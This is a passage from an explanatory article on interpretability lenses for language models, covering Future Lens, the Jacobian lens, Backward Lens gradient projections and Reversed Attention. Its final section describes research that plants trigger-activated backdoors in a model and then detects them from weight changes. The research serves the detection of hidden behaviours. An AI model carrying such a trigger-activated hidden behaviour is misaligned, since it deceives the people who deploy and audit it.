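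They then tested whether the model uses the forecast. First they trained a linear classifier to find a direction in the token embeddings that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. They trained it on words whose first letter and first sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 exceptions correctly in the three models, so the direction tracks sound and not just the first letter.

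Next they inverted the Future Lens map, which was easy because they had restricted its matrix to rotations and reflections. They used the inverse to map this direction back to the position where the model chooses the article. Shifting the hidden state along the resulting direction, to the average value for the other article, flipped the model's choice in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layers.

Kim and Lee conclude that the model forecasts the word after the article and uses its sound to choose "a" or "an". The forecast is well supported, but the steering result has another possible explanation. In late layers, the state also contains the model's preference for "a" or "an", which is an excellent clue to the sound of the following word, and the map may have learned to rely on it. Shifting the state would then change the article without going through the forecast. Kim and Lee call their probe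 a limited account of the computation and leave the exact circuit to later work.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also takes later tokens into account. Like the tuned lens, it puts a matrix for each layer in front of the logit lens:

JacobianLens(h) = LogitLens(J · h)

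J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 prompts

The derivative measures how much each entry of the final hidden state changes when an entry of the current state changes slightly. If raising one entry by 0.1 raises an entry of the final state by 0.3, the matrix has a 3 in the corresponding place. Because t′ can be the current position or any later one, a token can rank high if the state makes the model more likely to produce it at some point, even if it won't come next. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one context. Replacing J with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

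On a prompt whose answer is "red", with Mars as an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens showed "red" from fairly early layers onward and hardly showed "Mars". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" in lower ones. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered those steps more often than either other lens. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four, which included poetry and arithmetic.

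The researchers checked the readings by changing the hidden states. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they replaced the part along the lens's "spider" direction with the "ant" equivalent, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One intervention suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 plans some rhymes that a small model improvises. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". Changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it, the kind of effect that Nainani and colleagues look for and did not find in Gemma's couplet. A single couplet can't show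 how often Claude plans rhymes this way.

Unlike Future Lens, the Jacobian lens outputs a ranked list of single tokens, with no indication of when each might appear. It shows the concept of blackmail, for instance, as "black" and "ext". An extension in the Jacobian lens paper handles longer words by averaging the model's hidden states just before each of about 12,700 common words. It can read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, but like the tuned lens it sometimes gives the answer too early.

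An outside reviewer invited by Anthropic reproduced the main method with two collaborators on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses about a model's reasoning, but less so for confirming them. He attributes most of its measured advantage over the logit lens to the inclusion of later tokens, since versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. If he is right, the lens works well largely because hidden states contain information about more than the next token, as Future Lens suggested.

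The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer in the amateur test on GPT-2, which seems to contradict this. That test mainly measured how highly each lens ranks the model's own next token. Anthropic's researchers found the same weakness in Claude, where their lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's output through most of the network. They see this as a benefit, because a lens that predicts the output tends to hide the steps before it.

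That defence doesn't cover the whole test, which also scored the lenses on tokens up to five positions further ahead. The Jacobian lens should have an advantage there, but it again did worse than the plain lens. The small number of text sequences, 30 at first and later 150, is unlikely to be the reason, since ten prompts were enough in Claude. The test did not look for unstated intermediate steps, where the Jacobian lens does best, and models this small may have few of them. So far there is no reason to prefer the Jacobian lens to the plain one for GPT-2, the model that VISIT reads.

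## What Backward Lens proved about gradients and tested by editing

VISIT and Future Lens read vectors that a trained model computes while it predicts text. Training also sends vectors called gradients backward through the model, from the error at the output to the first layer. Katz and colleagues used the logit lens to project these gradients into the model's vocabulary, which, as far as they know, nobody had done before with a language model. Backward Lens won a Best Paper Award at EMNLP 2024, a conference on natural language processing.

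### The backward pass

Suppose GPT-2 completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Barcelona" and we want to train it to answer "Paris". Training needs a measure of the model's error, called the loss. Here the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to "Paris", so the loss is about 2.3 when that probability is 10% and 0.1 when it is 90%.

A procedure called backpropagation then works out how each weight affects the loss, starting at the last layer. For a matrix W that turns an input x into an output z = x · W, it uses a vector δ, the vector-Jacobian product or VJP. Each entry of δ shows how much the loss rises when the matching entry of z rises slightly. Two multiplications follow:

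gradient of W = xᵀ · δ

VJP for x = δ · Wᵀ

Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from W. The second result goes back to the layer below, much as a hidden state goes forward to the layer above, so Katz and colleagues describe VJPs as the hidden states of the backward pass.

### Six vectors for 4,096 neurons

The product xᵀ · δ multiplies every entry of x by every entry of δ. With x = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1), the gradient has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). Both rows are multiples of δ, so the matrix has only one independent direction, and its rank is 1.

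In a prompt of n tokens, every token has its own input and its own VJP, and the gradient is the sum of their products:

gradient of W = x₁ᵀ · δ₁ + x₂ᵀ · δ₂ + … + xₙᵀ · δₙ

A sum of n matrices of rank 1 has a rank of at most n, so the gradient's rank can't exceed the prompt's length. The rank is lower if some of the vectors are zero or linear combinations of the others. Earlier researchers had noticed that a single input gives a low-rank gradient but had not predicted the rank for a whole prompt.

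GPT-2 splits "Lionel Messi plays for" into six tokens: "L", "ion", "el", "Messi", "plays" and "for". In GPT-2 medium, each MLP matrix has 4,096 neurons, so reading its gradient neuron by neuron would take 4,096 projections. Six are enough, because the update to every neuron is a weighted mix of the same six vectors.

Katz and colleagues measured the rank for 100 CounterFact prompts on GPT-2 and Llama2-7B. It equalled the prompt's length more than 98.5% of the time in every layer except the last, where it was 1. After the last layer's attention, no information moves between positions, so that layer's MLP can affect the prediction only through the final token, and the VJPs of all the other tokens are zero.

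The bound is useful for single prompts but not for ordinary training, which adds up the gradients of many texts. An MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium already has a rank of at most 1,024, so the lemma adds no further limit for a batch of more than 1,024 tokens.

### Why the vector passed back reads as words

The logit lens needs a vector the same length as a hidden state. That vector is the input x for FF1, the first MLP matrix, and the VJP for FF2, the second.

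The content of the VJP follows from the loss. For each token's score at the output, the VJP contains the token's probability, and for the target it contains the probability minus 1. Suppose the model gives Barcelona 0.7, Madrid 0.2 and Paris 0.1, and the target is Paris. Going back through the decoding matrix turns these numbers into a weighted sum of the three tokens' vectors:

0.7 · Barcelona + 0.2 · Madrid − 0.9 · Paris

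Training subtracts this vector, which adds the embedding for Paris and subtracts fractions of those for Barcelona and Madrid. The logit lens ranks Paris last when applied to the vector itself, so Katz and colleagues read a VJP's least probable tokens instead of its most probable ones. The vector also shrinks as the model learns. Once Paris has a probability of 0.99, the coefficient on its embedding is only −0.01.

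Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the same vector also reaches all the earlier layers, where it mixes with the error passed back through the layers in between. It is therefore part of the gradient of every MLP layer.

The backward pass through the decoding matrix also compresses the error. In the largest version of GPT-2, it goes from 50,257 values, one per token, to 1,600, the size of a hidden state. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) tests how much such a restriction matters. In the larger model tested, halving the number of independent directions in the error sent back raised the loss by 0.0586, although the forward pass and the decoding matrix's own update stayed the same. So the model uses more than half of those directions, but this result alone doesn't show that the ordinary limit is harmful.

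### Imprint and shift

Katz and colleagues then asked what an MLP layer would do differently if it received the same input again after one training step. Let η be the size of the step and a the vector of coefficients that FF2 receives. For neuron j, the two matrices change as follows:

FF1: match with the input = x · FF1[j] − η · ‖x‖² · δ₁[j]

FF2: contribution to the output = a[j] · FF2[j] − η · a[j]² · δ₂

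Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the VJPs of the two matrices' outputs, and ‖x‖² is the squared length of the input.

In FF1, training adds the input to some neurons and subtracts it from others, depending on the sign of δ₁[j]. The first group then responds more strongly to similar inputs, and the second group less strongly. Backward Lens calls this the imprint.

In FF2, a[j]² is never negative, so every neuron's contribution moves in the same direction, against δ₂ and towards the target, which is the shift. The update adds some of the "Paris" vector to a neuron with a coefficient of 2 and subtracts some from a neuron with a coefficient of −0.1. The model then multiplies the second neuron by −0.1, so its contribution also moves towards "Paris".

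In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the input to FF1 projects to "Team" and "team" at the token "for", and to "football" and "golf" at "plays". For this edit, FF1 therefore receives copies of vectors about teams and sport, while the VJP at "for" adds "Paris" to FF2.

The proof covers the two matrices separately and one token's update at a time. In a real gradient step, both matrices change, and each token's update also affects the other tokens to the extent that their inputs are similar. The formulas therefore predict the direction of each change better than its exact size.

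### What the projections showed

For the prompt "Obama grew up in" with the target "Paris", the VJPs in most layers of GPT-2 small have "Paris" as their least probable token, and some have related words such as "Macron". When Katz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to complete "Pikachu is a type of" with "music", the VJPs of the last token in the upper layers had "Pokémon" at the top and "music" at the bottom. The update therefore removes the old answer and adds the new one. Across the 100 prompts, the VJP of the last token ranked the target among the least probable tokens in nearly all layers, though somewhat less so in the first few.

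In Llama2-7B, the target was often not at the bottom. For the Messi prompt, "Paris" ranked second to last at the final token, with an empty token below it. When the researchers changed Eddy Cue's employer from Apple to the BBC, "BBC" ranked third to last at the final token, again with the empty token below it, though it came last at some other positions. The prediction that the target comes last assumes that the tokens' vectors are broadly alike and ignores the final layer norm, so a few exceptions don't contradict the account. But someone who read only the bottom token there would have missed the target in both cases.

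Very short vectors also produce misleading labels. Layer norm includes a small constant to prevent division by zero, and when a VJP is short enough, this constant is larger than the vector's variance. The lens then gives nearly the same tokens as it would for a vector of zeros, such as "VIDIA" at the bottom of the ranking. Rescaling the VJPs before the projection made the target appear in more places, but it also makes negligible updates look as important as large ones, so a reader still needs the original lengths.

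The lengths of the VJPs show where training changes the model most. In GPT-2 XL, they were large at the subject's tokens in the early layers and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers. Most other VJPs were close to zero. Katz and colleagues suggest that the early updates may change the information that attention later carries from the subject to the end of the prompt.

A VJP can be long without being readable. In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the VJPs at "Messi" and "for" are equally long, at 0.165, and much longer than the other four. The one at "for" has "Paris" at the bottom, but the one at "Messi" has the fragments "vu", "igmat" and "tain". This method therefore leaves half of the main update in that layer unexplained.

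### Editing without a backward pass

If the shift mainly adds the target's vector to FF2, it should be possible to edit a model without computing a gradient. Katz and colleagues tested this with a method they call forward pass shift. They run the prompt once, record the coefficients aₙ that FF2 receives at the last token in a chosen layer, look up the target's vector D[t] in the decoding matrix, and change the weights directly:

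FF2 ← FF2 + η · aₙᵀ · D[t]

Backward Lens made 1,000 separate CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and compared the results with those of ordinary fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a small network to turn gradients into edits. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer, and the paraphrase score is how often it does so when the prompt is reworded. The neighbourhood score is the model's accuracy on similar prompts whose answers should stay the same.

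| Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighbourhood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.21 |
| Forward pass shift, layer 35 | 99.4 | 41.55 | 6.02 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100 | 46.1 | 5.59 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.91 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 10.98 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.73 |

The shortcut matches ROME on the edited prompt but generalises much less well to paraphrases. The model also loses almost half of its correct answers on neighbouring prompts, while with ROME it loses very few. The shortcut has little effect on predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises from 93.56 to 93.66, compared with 103.42 after fine-tuning the same layer.

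The formula explains why the edit damages neighbouring prompts. For another prompt with coefficients a′, the edit adds η · (a′ · aₙ) · D[t] to the layer's output, so its effect varies between prompts only with the similarity a′ · aₙ. If the edited prompt has coefficients (2, 1, 0), a paraphrase with (2, 0.5, 0) gets 4.5 units of the new answer and a neighbouring prompt with (1.5, 1, 1) gets 4.

The success rate alone is weak support for the theory. The decoding matrix scores "Paris" by how far the final hidden state points along the "Paris" vector, so adding that vector in a late layer should raise the score regardless of how backpropagation works. The comparison with fine-tuning is better evidence. If the shortcut approximates a real gradient update, it should have the same faults, and its paraphrase and neighbourhood scores are closer to those of fine-tuning in layer 35 than to ROME's.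 But two different weight changes could produce similar average scores, so comparing the changes directly would be a stronger test.

The results are also somewhat optimistic, because Katz and colleagues chose the layer and step size that scored best on the benchmark itself. They narrowed the choice to layers 30 to 40 with 50 trial prompts, then used layer 35 and a step size of 0.24. They present the method as a case study rather than a rival to existing editing methods, and warn that such benchmarks may not distinguish a real edit from a general shift towards one output.

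Layer 35 of 48 is well past the second quarter of the model, where the last token's VJPs are longest. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in the forward pass. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, they trained lenses for many components of a model and found that the components where a behaviour was most visible were not necessarily the best places to change it.

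### How far the account extends

The rank lemma holds in models with layer norms, since it depends only on how a matrix turns its inputs into outputs. The description of the VJP as a sum of token vectors is less exact, because Katz and colleagues left out layer norms, bias vectors and dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training. But their projections come from real models with layer norms, and they could still read the target in most layers.

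The choice of optimiser matters more, because Katz and colleagues analysed gradients from plain gradient descent, while much training uses methods such as Adam, which scales each weight's update separately. The VJPs stay the same, but the update to the matrix may have a different rank and combine the vectors in different proportions. The experiments also covered one prompt and one step at a time and kept the token vectors fixed, whereas a model trained from scratch learns its token vectors along with everything else. They therefore explain a small correction to a trained model better than how the model acquired its knowledge.

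It is also unclear whether gradients in the early layers use the coordinates of the decoding matrix. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) describes a way to train for this property by adding a loss term that is low when the gradient at each input token's embedding decodes to that token. Ordinary training has no such term, so projections of early-layer gradients are not guaranteed to be meaningful.

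### The backward pass through attention

Backward Lens covers only MLP layers. Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, derived the corresponding equations for attention heads. They found that backpropagation computes a second attention map for each head, with one entry R for every pair of tokens i and j:

R[i, j] = A[i, j] · (e[i, j] − average of e[i, ·]) · constant

A is the ordinary attention score. e[i, j] is how much the loss would change if position i took in more of the value stored at token j. The average is weighted by the attention scores. A negative R means that training will increase the attention from i to j. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between "Italy" and "France", with e equal to −1 and 1 respectively. The average is 0, so before applying the constant, R is −0.5 for "Italy" and 0.5 for "France", and a training step moves attention towards "Italy".

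This is close to one of their examples. For the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of", with the target "Florence", they looked at the attention head with the largest map among the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. Its map increases attention to "Italy" and reduces attention to "France".

Backward Lens tested whether large maps identify important heads by switching off all heads and restoring them one by one, starting with those that had the largest maps. Each order was scored by the area under the curve of the model's accuracy as heads were restored. On naming capitals after five worked examples, this order scored 0.42, compared with 0.40 for an order from causal mediation, which intervenes on each head in turn, and 0.19 for a random order. With only one example, causal mediation often did better, scoring 0.15 against 0.07 on antonyms. The maps take much less compute, since they need one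 forward and one backward pass per prompt instead of a forward pass for every head.

Katz and Wolf also added the average map for a task to the model's attention scores, without changing the weights. With one worked example, GPT-2 XL's accuracy on antonyms rose from 18% to 56%. The method requires prompts of identical length and format, and full gradient descent does better. A map shows how training would change a head, which may differ from what the head does now.

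### Reading what fine-tuning changed

A gradient describes one proposed training step, but researchers have since used similar projections to examine the result of many steps by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics. The researchers averaged the difference between each fine-tuned model's hidden states and the original's over the first few tokens of unrelated web text, then decoded it with the logit lens and Patchscopes. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its decoded difference included "cat" and "kitty".

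The researchers attribute these traces to a theme shared by all the training examples, and mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them. This fits the idea of a shift, since many updates towards the same words would add up, while updates towards varied words would partly cancel out. But the researchers did not trace the individual updates, so the link to Backward Lens is only plausible.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They gave versions of Qwen3.5-4B a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, and looked for it without using the trigger. They found the directions in which fine-tuning had most changed the matrices that write into the residual stream, including each MLP layer's last matrix, and projected those directions into the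 vocabulary.

The choice of lens made a large difference. For a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales, the highest-ranked whale-related word was 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the Jacobian lens and first with the J++-lens, which refines the Jacobian lens by filtering out noisy contexts. The J++-lens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

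Petrowitsch and colleagues also examined the matrices that read from the residual stream, using the same sum of products as the rank lemma. Training builds changes to these matrices out of their own inputs, so the changes should carry an imprint of the trigger. For three of the five backdoors, their method ranked a trigger word first or second in the vocabulary. The other two had artificial strings as triggers, which ranked 112th and 811th, behind words of the hidden behaviour such as "whale" and "hate".

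The team also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Where the method had found the trigger in a backdoored model, it also ranked that trigger high in the control. The projection therefore identifies what the model learned to read, and an auditor would still have to test each candidate in a prompt to see whether it changes the model's behavior. The backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. The researchers did not test smaller shares, which would be more realistic and probably harder to find.
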